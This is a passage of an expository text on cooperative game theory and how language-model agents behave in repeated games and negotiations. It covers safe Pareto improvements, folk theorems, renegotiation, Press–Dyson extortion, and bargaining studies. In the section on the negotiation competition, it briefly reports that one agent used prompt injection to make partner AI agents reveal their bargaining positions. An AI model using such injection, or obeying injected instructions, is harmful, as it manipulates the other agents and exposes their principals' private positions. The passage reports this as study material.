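The conditions are demanding. The players must know each other's payoffs, commit independently, and be able to verify each other's programs. They must also believe that others will not bargain harder against them for being willing to renegotiate, and they must choose to renegotiate when it makes no difference to their expected payoff.

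### Higher demands and other objections

A player who expects conflict to do little harm may demand more. In the desert example, the commissions treat a clash as worth −3, but their governments know it is worth 1. A government therefore gains exactly 1 more if its commission demands the desert than if it refrains, whatever the other commission does. This gives both governments a reason to appoint aggressive commissions. Such commissions are more likely to start a real war if one government later declines the arrangement.

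In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's plan for 2026, DiGiovanni considers two safeguards. An agent satisfies *participation independence* if it makes the same demands as it would if the other side had not joined the safe improvement. It satisfies *foreknowledge independence* if it would also have made the same demands had it known in advance that the other side would not join. An agent that demands 60 percent whether or not the other side joins meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 percent had it known in advance that the other side would not join. Researchers have not settled whether the second condition is necessary.

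Another objection is that agents may not play isomorphic games alike, as the approach assumes. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) defend this assumption in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* as more plausible than any prediction of which equilibrium players will choose. Whether it holds for language models is an empirical question, and there is reason to doubt it. These models react to the wording of a game and tend to favor the option listed first, so they might dare more often in a token game than in the original. The improvement would then not be guaranteed.

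Even a valid safe improvement is only certain to be better than the default. The players might prefer a third option, and DiGiovanni's agenda treats the reasons for choosing the safe improvement over such alternatives as an open problem. Disagreement over which safe improvement to adopt is less damaging, because the players then return to the original game.

The agenda also warns that early decisions could rule out safe improvements later. For example, a rule that an AI system may never change its values without human approval could prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human is reachable. The Center plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments of this kind, overlook safe improvements in situations that clearly call for them, or reason about them incorrectly. The tests would begin with conversations, then move to games such as Welfare Diplomacy and negotiations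 between agents.

### Adoption as a sign of cooperativeness

In ordinary Chicken, an agent that always dares against a partner that always swerves reaches (5, 1), which is on the frontier unless player 2 can concede. If the same agent agrees to the token game, it still gets 5, but its partner gets 3 instead of 1. Its agreement is therefore evidence that it will help its partner when doing so doesn't lower its own payoff, and the outcome test misses this evidence.

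Adopting a safe Pareto improvement is not evidence of generosity, because it leaves demands where they were. An agent that insists on 80 percent of every surplus can adopt one without asking for any less, and a purely selfish agent would adopt one to protect itself from damaging conflict. One-sided improvements are more informative, because in the payments version of Bach or Stravinsky, player 2 gains nothing by agreeing. Even there, player 2 might refuse in order to get a share of player 1's gain, or out of a reasonable fear that player 1 will insist on Bach more often once a mismatch does less harm.

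To check whether that fear is justified, an evaluator can compare the agent's demands in three conditions: when its partner accepts the safe improvement, when its partner declines it, and when the agent knows from the start that none is available. An agent that adopts the improvement and makes the same demands in all three has made conflict less harmful without using that as leverage.

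## Repeated games: many efficient equilibria and the threats behind them

Most safe Pareto improvements require binding commitments. Players who meet repeatedly often don't need them, because each can make its future behavior depend on what the other does now. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. It also creates many other equilibria, some lopsided and some wasteful. The threats that sustain these equilibria can be a problem for an agent that accepts every Pareto improvement, since carrying out a threat often hurts both sides.

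### The folk theorem

The main result about repeated games is the *folk theorem*, so named because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. It relies on three ideas.

- A player's *minmax payoff* is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to, given that the player replies as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because a player facing a defector does best by defecting too.
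- The *feasible and individually rational set* contains every payoff combination that the players can reach on average and that gives each of them more than their minmax payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is the part of the four-sided feasible region where both players get more than 1.
- *Patience* is the discount factor $\delta$ from Rubinstein's bargaining model, applied here to each round's payoffs. We can also read $\delta$ as the probability that there will be a next round.

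If player $i$ receives $u_i(t)$ in round $t$, the player's average payoff over an endless game is

$$(1-\delta)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\delta^{t-1}u_i(t).$$

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a strong version for two players. For every feasible and individually rational payoff combination, some subgame perfect equilibrium (one without empty threats) gives exactly those average payoffs if $\delta$ is close enough to 1.

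In their construction, the two players follow an agreed plan until one departs from it. Each then holds the other to the minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the plan. If either departs from the punishment, it restarts. With three or more players, the theorem needs an extra condition that lets the group reward those who carried out a punishment.

### How patient the players must be

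The simplest strategy of this kind is *grim trigger*: cooperate until anyone defects, then defect forever. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who keeps cooperating averages 3. A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

$$3 \geq 5(1-\delta) + 1\delta,$$

which holds when $\delta$ is at least 1/2.

The same threat can enforce an unequal arrangement. Suppose both players see a fair coin toss before each round. On heads they both cooperate, and on tails player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates. The average payoffs are (4, 1.5), which is on the Pareto frontier. Player 2 is most tempted to defect on heads, when defecting gains 2 immediately. Permanent defection would then lower player 2's average payoff by only 0.5 per round, from 1.5 to 1. Player 2 therefore follows the plan if $0.5\delta \geq 2(1-\delta)$,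 or $\delta \geq 0.8$.

| Plan, with permanent defection after any departure | Average payoffs | Smallest discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3, 3 | 1/2 |
| Coin toss between mutual cooperation and player 1 exploiting player 2 | 4, 1.5 | 4/5 |
| Coin toss between mutual cooperation and mutual defection | 2, 2 | 2/3 |
| Both always defect | 1, 1 | any |

Very patient players can sustain even more unequal splits, such as an average of about (4.27, 1.1), which requires a discount factor of about 0.95. A player can also use extortion strategies to push a partner toward such a split. Repetition therefore makes efficiency possible but doesn't determine who gets the surplus.

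It doesn't guarantee efficiency either. Permanent defection remains an equilibrium however patient the players are, because neither gains by cooperating alone. In the plan that averages (2, 2), a player who cooperates in a round meant for defection breaks the plan, so the threat that sustains cooperation in half the rounds also discourages it in the others.

In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, every efficient outcome is individually rational, so repeating the game leaves the players with the same choice among those outcomes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld make a similar point about folk theorems for players who can make commitments. These players can reach any efficient, individually rational outcome, but they still have to agree on one.

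These results also depend on the players not knowing when the game will end. If they know which round of a prisoner's dilemma is the last, both will defect in it, so a threat to defect there cannot deter defection in the round before. The same argument applies to each earlier round, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect in every round. But Fudenberg and Maskin showed that if there is a small chance that a player will follow some fixed plan regardless of self-interest, a long enough game has equilibria close to any individually rational payoffs. The payoffs depend on which plan the players suspect, so this doesn't select a split either.

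### When accepting an improvement removes a threat

Ray's (2006) lecture notes, *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, use a three-action game to show how a later Pareto improvement can undermine earlier cooperation.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two players play this game twice and add up their payoffs. They agree to play (A, A) first, then (B, B) if both complied and (C, C) if someone did not. Complying gives 4 + 3 = 7, while deviating in the first round gives 5 + 1 = 6, so both comply. Both (B, B) and (C, C) are equilibria of the one-round game, so in the second round neither player can gain by deviating alone, even from the punishment.

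But the players might talk again before the second round. If someone has deviated, both can gain by switching from (C, C) to (B, B), and two agents that accept every Pareto improvement will switch. A deviation then gives 5 + 3 = 8, which is more than 7, so they can no longer sustain (A, A) in the first round. The best they can do is play (B, B) twice, for 6 each, which is 1 less than each could get if they were unwilling to make that switch.

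Grim trigger has the same weakness. After a defection, the players get (1, 1) forever, though both would rather return to (3, 3). If one player always believes the other's promise and agrees to start again, the other can defect in every round and get 5 while the first gets 0. A player who expects another defection has no reason to agree, because 0 is worse than 1, so cooperation does not resume. Canceling the punishment is a Pareto improvement once the defection has happened, but a player does not benefit from having a known policy of canceling punishments.

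### A punishment that someone wants to carry out

In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) looked for equilibria that survive such conversations. They call a subgame perfect equilibrium *weakly renegotiation-proof* if none of its possible continuations, from any point in the game, is better for both players than another. Grim trigger fails because continued cooperation is better for both than permanent defection.

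Farrell conjectured in 1983 that only permanent defection would survive such a requirement in the prisoner's dilemma. Van Damme (1986) disproved this in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. If players are patient enough, they can sustain every feasible and individually rational outcome with punishments that benefit the player who carries them out.

In the running example, suppose player 1 defects when both should have cooperated. The next round is a penalty round, in which player 1 cooperates while player 2 defects, giving payoffs of (0, 5). Both then return to cooperation. If player 1 also defects during the penalty round, another penalty round follows.

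1. Defecting gains player 1 two units now, 5 instead of 3, and costs three units in the next round, 0 instead of 3. It does not pay if $3\delta \geq 2$, or $\delta \geq 2/3$.
2. Refusing the penalty gains player 1 one unit now, 1 instead of 0, and again costs three in the next round. It does not pay if $3\delta \geq 1$, or $\delta \geq 1/3$.
3. Player 2 gets 5 in the penalty round, more than the 3 from ordinary cooperation, so player 2 has no reason to cancel it.

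This arrangement therefore sustains cooperation when the discount factor is at least 2/3. The penalty outcome (0, 5) is efficient, so skipping it cannot make both players better off. An agent can punish in this way and still accept every Pareto improvement, because forgiving the other player would make the agent worse off.

Grim trigger needs a discount factor of only 1/2, and a longer penalty can also work at that level. Suppose a coin toss after each penalty round decides whether the offender owes another. At a discount factor of 1/2, the offender expects an average payoff of exactly 1, which is just low enough to deter defection. The other player expects 4⅓, and this pair of payoffs is one end of the individually rational part of the frontier. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989), a short reply to van Damme, confirms that renegotiation does not raise the patience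 required for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

Weak renegotiation-proofness allows inefficient equilibria. Ray points out that permanent defection satisfies it, because that equilibrium has only one continuation. Farrell and Maskin therefore also define a strong version, which excludes any equilibrium with a continuation worse for both players than some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. For very patient players in the prisoner's dilemma, this removes the inefficient equilibria but leaves every individually rational point on the frontier. Both (3, 3) and (4, 1.5) remain, so the strong version does not determine how the players split the gains.

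### Games in which renegotiation does limit cooperation

The prisoner's dilemma is unusually favorable because a player can keep the other's payoff low while getting more than mutual cooperation would give. Farrell and Maskin show that this is impossible in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win scores 1 and a loss or tie scores 0. In the only equilibrium of a single game, both players choose at random and average 1/3. If they took turns winning, they could average 1/2 each.

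To punish player 1, player 2 must choose actions that keep player 1's payoff low even when player 1 makes the best reply. But player 2 then gets no more than that best reply would give player 1. No weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium improves on 1/3 each. Players who always take joint gains when they arise therefore end up with an inefficient outcome, even if they are very patient.

Such games are exceptional. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) proved that generic two-player games have an efficient, weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium when the players are sufficiently patient. "Generic" here excludes only games with special combinations of payoffs.

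Renegotiation can also narrow the range of possible splits. Farrell and Maskin consider two identical firms that collude to earn the largest joint profit. Each must receive more than one ninth of that profit if the firms compete by choosing quantities, and almost a third if they compete by choosing prices. To punish a firm with a tiny share, its rival would have to hold it to even less while still earning at least its own large share, which is impossible in these markets.

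In *A Note on Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Guenther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2018) found an error in Farrell and Maskin's proof of sufficient conditions for weak renegotiation-proofness and gave a correct proof under slightly stronger conditions. Van Damme's result for the prisoner's dilemma has a separate proof.

All these results assume that the original plan does not bind the players once both prefer something else. Farrell and Maskin describe work by de Marzo that drops this assumption and lets any player insist on returning to the original plan at any time. Every efficient outcome that gives each player more than the minmax payoff then survives. How much openness to renegotiation damages cooperation therefore depends partly on whether agents treat earlier agreements as binding norms.

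### Algorithms that cooperate without being easy to exploit

Computer scientists have used the folk theorem to design agents. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) gives an efficient method for finding an equilibrium of any two-player repeated game in which players care about their long-run average payoff. The strategies it finds need only a small, fixed amount of memory, as grim trigger does. The method does not extend easily to larger groups. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2008) shows that finding even an approximate equilibrium is computationally intractable with three players, under a standard assumption about which problems are hard.

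Computing an equilibrium is useful only if the partner plays its part. In *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games*, DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022) designed LAFF, an algorithm for partners of unknown type. It chooses among several sub-algorithms, each optimal against one class of partner, and switches to a policy that enforces a fair outcome if it detects signs of exploitation. LAFF aims to be *non-exploitable*, meaning a partner has no incentive to adopt a strategy that holds the agent to a fair payoff or less. This definition requires a standard of fairness that the Pareto criterion does not supply. The Cooperative AI Foundation likewise lists exploitability as a separate property from searching for Pareto improvements.

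Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that no learner can reliably cooperate with all partners that adapt to its behavior.

Part of the difficulty is that ordinary regret ignores how a partner would have retaliated. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that accounts for this retaliation. Under their measure, constant defection against a grim-trigger partner would have earned 5 once and 1 afterward, so a patient player has no reason to regret cooperating. The measure led to more cooperative play and higher payoffs in experiments with games such as the Stag Hunt. In that game, two hunters do best by pursuing a stag together, but each can safely catch a hare alone. The new measure is harder to optimize, though, and the algorithms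 that minimize it directly need either a powerful optimization subroutine or opponents that change slowly.

### What language models do in repeated games

In experiments by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 behaved much like grim trigger in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, continuing to defect after its partner had defected only once. The threat of permanent defection can deter a partner that anticipates it, but carrying it out leaves no way to recover from a mistake. If the partner also stops cooperating, both get 1 in every later round. If the partner returns to cooperation and GPT-4 keeps defecting, GPT-4 gets 5 and the partner gets 0, so an outcome test would classify every later round as efficient. A single penalty round followed by (3, 3) would be equally efficient and far less one-sided.

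GPT-4's failure to take turns in their version of Bach or Stravinsky was a different problem. Alternating was an efficient equilibrium that needed no threats, since neither player gains by attending a concert alone.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found more flexible behavior in agents based on Google's Gemini Pro. In one of their games, agents bid for shares of a resource, and each pays its bid and receives a proportional share. When two agents both value the whole resource at 2, each bids 0.5 in equilibrium and gets a net payoff of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource, but its payoff rises to 0.9. Each agent still has an incentive to deviate, because it can get about 1.2 by bidding 0.35 against a bid of 0.1.

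The results depended heavily on the prompt. Agents told to maximize their payoff in the current round settled at the equilibrium. Agents told to maximize their total payoff over many rounds changed their actions slowly, and their final actions depended on their initial ones. With a third prompt, agents were told that everyone would gain if they all lowered their bids by the same factor. They were also told to signal cooperation with low bids, match low bids from others and punish exploitation. These agents approached the Pareto frontier over three successive ten-round runs and settled at the largest total payoff.

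In one round, an agent that had bid 0.1 against 0.2 noticed that its payoff had risen to 0.57 although it received only a third of the resource. It kept its bid at 0.1 to encourage the other agent to bid the same. This is evidence that the model can carry out a cooperative plan and tolerate a temporary disadvantage. The prompt had already described the Pareto improvement, so the round does not test whether the model searches for such improvements.

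In the second game, two producers chose quantities, both starting at the equilibrium quantity of 5. One agent cut its output to 4 and then to 3.75, and by the fifth round the other had followed it to 3.75, which maximizes their total payoff. The researchers then made the opponent raise its output to 5.625, and the agent retaliated by producing 5. When they made the opponent cut its output to 2.5, the agent returned to 3.75. The opponent's cut resembles the penalty round in the prisoner's dilemma, since it lowers the offender's payoff and raises the other producer's. But the researchers controlled that cut, so the experiment tested whether the agent would forgive, not whether it would accept a penalty itself.

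Cooperation weakened as the known end of the game approached. Output rose to 4.5 in round 9, and in the last round an agent produced 5.25, its best reply. The agents stopped cooperating when no later rounds remained, but they did not defect in every round the way backward induction implies they should.

Cooperation also failed when the agents valued the goods very differently. Small differences had little effect, but beyond some point the agents switched suddenly to selfish best replies. In larger groups, agents that saw only the group's total output acted erratically and did not approach the frontier. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents are not fully rational, because the total is all an agent needs to calculate its own payoff. But these agents did not know how many others were playing, which an agent must know to work out its share of the cooperative output.

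## Efficient outcomes in which one side takes most of the surplus

The lopsided equilibria of repeated games depend on both players following a plan. But one player can produce a lopsided split alone, by using a strategy that makes conceding the partner's best reply. If the partner concedes fully, the outcome is on the Pareto frontier, so an agent can take most of the surplus and still get a perfect efficiency score.

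### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that tie the two players' average payoffs together. The agent remembers only the previous round and cooperates with a probability that depends on what both players did in it. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it can choose these probabilities so that

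$$s_X - 1 = \chi\,(s_Y - 1),$$

where $s_X$ is the agent's average payoff, $s_Y$ is the partner's, and 1 is the payoff from mutual defection. The number $\chi$ is the *extortion factor*. If it is 3, the agent gains three times as much over mutual defection as its partner does. Press and Dyson give this example of a strategy with a factor of 3:

| Previous round | Chance that the agent cooperates next | Agent's gain over 1 | Partner's gain over 1 | Agent's gain minus 3 × partner's |
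|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Only the agent cooperated | 1/2 | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson prove the result with determinants, but it also follows from counting how often the agent changes its action. In a long game, the agent must stop cooperating as often as it starts again, give or take one. It stops with probability 4/26 after both cooperated and 13/26 after only the agent cooperated. It starts again with probability 7/26 after only the partner cooperated. The last column shows these probabilities multiplied by 26, with a minus sign where the agent stops. Since stops and starts balance, the last column must average zero over the whole game. The agent's average gain is therefore three times its partner's, whatever the partner does.

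The partner gets the most by always cooperating. The agent then cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds and defects in the other 4, so it averages 3.73 per round and the partner averages 1.91. Every round ends at (3, 3) or (5, 0), so the average lies on the frontier between those two points. The combined payoff is also high, averaging 5.64 out of a possible 6.

As the factor increases, the split becomes more unequal and the payoffs approach (4⅓, 1), where the individually rational part of the frontier ends and the partner has no reason to cooperate. Press and Dyson also simulated a partner that made small changes to its strategy whenever they raised its own payoff. Against a factor of 5, all ten simulated partners ended up giving the agent its maximum of 3.94 and getting 1.59 themselves. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens.

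### Partners that do not give way

The table shows how the strategy with a factor of 3 does against other partners over a long game.

| Partner | Agent's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Uses the same extortion strategy | 1 | 1 |

Only the first pair reaches the frontier. Tit-for-tat repeats the other player's previous action, so the two players' average payoffs are equal in the long run. The only equal payoffs consistent with a factor of 3 are 1 each. *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma* (Young, 2017) found that tit-for-tat is also an efficient defense against extortion when the players take turns.

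In an online discussion of the result, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), the game theorists Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak point out that if two extortioners each insist on twice the other's gain, neither gains anything. Dyson adds that in a tournament run by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, an extortion strategy beat many of its opponents but had a low total score, while a generous strategy beat few but had a high total score. *The Art of War* reports that extortion and related strategies are generally unstable in evolving populations unless players can recognize whom they are facing.

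A partner that understands the strategy can refuse to cooperate, as in an ultimatum game, and accept a loss in the hope that the agent will lower its extortion factor. This is futile if the agent never changes its strategy. Experiments with people give conflicting results. Hilbe and colleagues found that people cooperated half as often with extortionate strategies as with generous ones, so generosity was more profitable. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) found the opposite and suggested that participants in the earlier experiment had too little opportunity to learn.

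### Nine language models in a supply negotiation

Language models can also reach highly efficient agreements that split the surplus very unequally. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Each unit cost the seller 30, and the buyer could resell it for 60. Only the buyer knew whether average demand was 80 units or 40. The two sides took turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

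The quantity determines the pair's joint profit, and the payment divides it. When average demand is 80, the best order is 80 units, which earns a joint profit of roughly 2,160 if demand is normally distributed. A contract for 80 units is fully efficient whether the payment is about 2,620, which gives nine tenths of that profit to the buyer, or about 4,340, which gives nine tenths to the seller.

In the core experiment of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The models reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time and obtained 95.4 percent of the largest possible surplus before discounting for delay. They took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in Liang and Xu's benchmark equilibrium. Under the experiment's discount factors, this delay reduced the surplus they obtained to 66.2 percent of the maximum.

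Liang and Xu conclude that a model's capability determines how much surplus a pair creates, while its vendor better predicts who gets it. Before subtracting the cost of delay, the vendors' most capable models obtained 98.9 percent of the possible surplus, their middle models 96.4 percent and their weakest 91.0 percent. Buyers received on average 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. The contrast between vendors is clearest among their most capable models.

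| Model | Efficiency with a copy | Buyer's share with a copy | Own share buying from other vendors | Own share selling to other vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.2% | 37.9% | 54.7% | 43.3% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 99.8% | 53.9% | 66.7% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 98.7% | 91.4% | about 60% | 27.3% |

When a model bargains with a copy of itself, its two roles together collect the whole surplus, so self-play can show which role does better but not how much the model takes from other models. Qwen3-Max buyers took 91 percent of the surplus from Qwen3-Max sellers but about 60 percent from sellers played by other vendors' models, so much of their success in self-play came from the seller's concessions.

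The stronger model also took more of the surplus when both models came from the same vendor. GPT-5.2 kept about 65 percent when selling to the weaker GPT-5-mini, which kept about 48 percent when selling to GPT-5.2. These mixed pairs were as efficient as pairs of identical models, so an efficiency score would not show this difference in shares.

Among the weakest models, 19.2 percent of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, even though the agents had instructions to reject such contracts. Two older models that do not reason before answering accounted for nearly all of these contracts. The rate was 0.6 percent for the middle group and zero for the most capable group.

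### Patience as a setting in the prompt

Liang and Xu told both agents each side's discount factor in the prompt, and these values had the strongest influence on the split. Buyers got 70.9 percent of the surplus when their discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 40.2 percent when the values were swapped. The buyers' equilibrium shares are about 91 and 13 percent, so patience shifted the split in the predicted direction, but the results stayed much closer to an even split.

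Liang and Xu's analysis explains only about 15 percent of the variation in buyers' shares and 7 percent of the variation in efficiency. They attribute 90 percent of the explained variation in shares to patience and 8 percent to capability. For efficiency, they attribute 7 percent to patience and 66 percent to capability. The analysis does not include the vendor as a factor, but the negotiations between different vendors' models give a more direct comparison. Reversing which side was more patient changed the buyer's share by about 35 percentage points, while reversing which vendor's model was selling changed it by 7 to 18 points.

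A principal can prompt its agent with a discount factor that differs from its true one. When the true discount factor was 0.9, sellers did best on average with all nine models if the prompt stated it accurately. But with five of the nine, buyers did better if the prompt described them as less patient than they were. A principal can therefore change how an agent divides the surplus without changing the agent's ability to find efficient contracts.

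### A market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the effect of unequal agents in a market for people's own belongings. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Claude agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. The company ran the market four times in parallel, but employees exchanged goods based only on the first run. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

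The agents in the real run made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars. In the mixed runs, participants with Opus completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. Across all four runs, Opus got an estimated 2.68 dollars more for the same item when selling and paid 2.45 dollars less when buying. The median price was 12 dollars. A broken folding bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for 65 dollars when Opus sold it and 38 dollars when Haiku did. If the buyer and seller both gained at either price, the two sales were equally efficient and the model affected only who got the 27-dollar difference.

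The participants did not seem to notice. On a fairness scale where 4 was the midpoint, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 their Haiku run, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Asking people whether a deal was fair is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how it divided the surplus. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a similar disadvantage in retail negotiations, where buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2 percent more than when both sides' agents were equally capable.

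### Pressing harder

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices in Project Deal, after accounting for the higher asking prices of aggressive sellers. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment that did find a relationship between bargaining style and results. It was a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for 451 agents, which took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, each agent negotiated with every other agent twice in each of three settings: the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The two contracts covered several issues, so the agents could create value by trading across them.

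A language model rated how much each prompt emphasized warmth and dominance. In negotiations that ended in a deal, dominant agents claimed more value and warm agents earned fewer points. But warm agents reached deals more often, and when failed negotiations were included, they earned more points and claimed more value in negotiations over the chair. Dominant agents still claimed more value in those negotiations, but their tendency to deadlock reduced this advantage. People chose their own prompts, so other features of the warmer prompts may explain part of the difference.

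One of the agents that claimed the most value used *prompt injection*, inserting instructions that made its partners reveal their bargaining positions. Those partners, also AI agents, gave the experience ratings in the bottom 12 percent. The agent that earned the most points in negotiations over contracts with several issues prepared extensively in private. It ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value and received the second-highest ratings from its partners, even though it obtained very favorable terms. An agent can therefore be good at both creating joint value and taking a large share of it, and its partners' satisfaction does not show how much it took.

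The damage from pressing also depends on the partner's alternatives. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes Jared Curhan, one of the competition's researchers, as saying that warmth may matter less when the power imbalance is extreme, because a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if it is treated badly. An efficiency score would therefore penalize hard bargaining least when the partner is least able to refuse.

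### Is taking most of the surplus a failure of cooperation?

One argument against counting such an outcome as a failure to cooperate is that the partner still gained. A partner that gives in to extortion gets 1.91 instead of the 1 it would get from mutual defection. The agent also has a principal, whose money it would be giving away if it asked for less than it could get. A seller's lawyer who wins a high price has not failed to cooperate with the buyer. An unequal split may even follow from a bargaining rule, as when two sides are dividing 100 dollars and one could get 60 dollars elsewhere.

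This argument works well for ordinary bargaining, but less well for extortion. The partner gains only relative to mutual defection, and the extortioner will defect if the partner resists. Compared with mutual cooperation, extortion raises the agent's payoff by 0.73 and lowers the partner's by 1.09. The same strategy takes three quarters of the surplus from a compliant partner but wastes all of it against a firm one, leaving both players with a payoff of 1. An agent using this strategy would still get the maximum score on an efficiency test that included only compliant partners.

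An agent may want a large share out of loyalty to its principal, but not every way of getting one is cooperative. If both principals send extortioners, each gets 1 when each could have had 3. Principals who don't yet know whose agent will be stronger might both prefer agents that ask for less. Press describes a cooperative use of the same mathematics. A player can choose probabilities that fix the other's average payoff at any value from 1 to 3, whatever the other does. Two such players could agree to give each other 3 and lower that payoff only to punish a violation.

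A large share of the surplus is weak evidence that an agent is uncooperative when it comes from having a better alternative to agreement or more patience. It is stronger evidence when the agent gets it by threatening an outcome that is worse for both sides.

### Measuring the share as well as the efficiency

The simplest fix is to report each side's share of the surplus alongside the efficiency score. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), a tournament of language models and other negotiating programs, also finds that a single deal rate leaves out much of what happens. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with an extortion factor of 3 gets 75 percent of the surplus from every partner that gains anything. Its efficiency ranges from perfect to the lowest possible, depending on how far the partner gives way. To calculate a share, the evaluator has to choose a disagreement point and assume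 that a unit of gain counts equally for both sides. This assumption is fairly modest when both sides are dividing money. Treating 50 percent as the correct share is a further judgment about fairness.

An evaluator can make that second judgment explicit by measuring how far an outcome is from a named bargaining solution. With mutual defection as the disagreement point, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all select (3, 3) in the prisoner's dilemma, so the extortion outcome of (3.73, 1.91) clearly misses all three. Liang and Xu's impatient buyers are harder to judge. They get 40.2 percent of the surplus, which is about 10 points below an even split but 27 points above their equilibrium share. Choosing between these standards requires deciding whether a more patient side deserves more.

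Testing agents with both compliant and firm partners exposes waste that doesn't appear with compliant partners alone, but the tester must decide how common each kind should be. Suppose some partners always cooperate and the rest play tit-for-tat. The extortioner averages 3.73 with the first kind and 1 with the second, while a tit-for-tat agent averages 3 with both. If more than about 73 percent of partners always cooperate, the extortioner has the higher average. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well in all the conditions they tested. They warn that results from a few arbitrarily chosen opponents may not generalize.

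In a negotiation, the evaluator must also decide how much a firm partner may reasonably insist on. A partner that refuses anything below 90 percent would make most agents look inefficient. If the partner instead holds out for 40 of 100 dollars, the evaluator can see what an agent does after its demand for 80 fails. The two sides split the full surplus if the agent comes down to 60, but both get nothing if it repeats its demand until time runs out.

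## Private information and unavoidable inefficiency

Suppose a seller would sell a bicycle for anything over 40 dollars, and a buyer would pay up to 60. A sale at any price in between would be a Pareto improvement on no sale. But neither knows the other's limit, so the seller asks for 52 dollars, the buyer offers 48, and they give up. An evaluator who knows both limits would record a missed joint gain. Yet both traders may have bargained as well as anyone in their position could, because no bargaining procedure guarantees every worthwhile trade when each side's limit is private.

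### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for one seller and one buyer of a single object. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but sees the other's value as an independent random draw from an interval in which every value is possible. Both care only about their expected profit. The theorem has four conditions:

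- *Overlapping values.* The two intervals overlap, so the traders can't be sure in advance that a sale is worthwhile.
- *Voluntary participation.* Each trader, knowing their own value, expects not to lose by taking part.
- *Truthful reporting.* Each trader does best by reporting their value honestly if the other does too.
- *No outside subsidy.* The seller receives only what the buyer pays.

Under these conditions, no procedure can transfer the object exactly when the buyer values it more.

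By the *revelation principle*, any limit on procedures in which traders report truthfully also applies to all other procedures, including ordinary haggling, in which people bluff. For any procedure and any equilibrium of bluffs, a trusted mediator could ask both traders for their true values, work out how each would have bluffed, and carry out the result. Lying to the mediator would amount to departing from one's own best bluff, so neither trader would gain by it.

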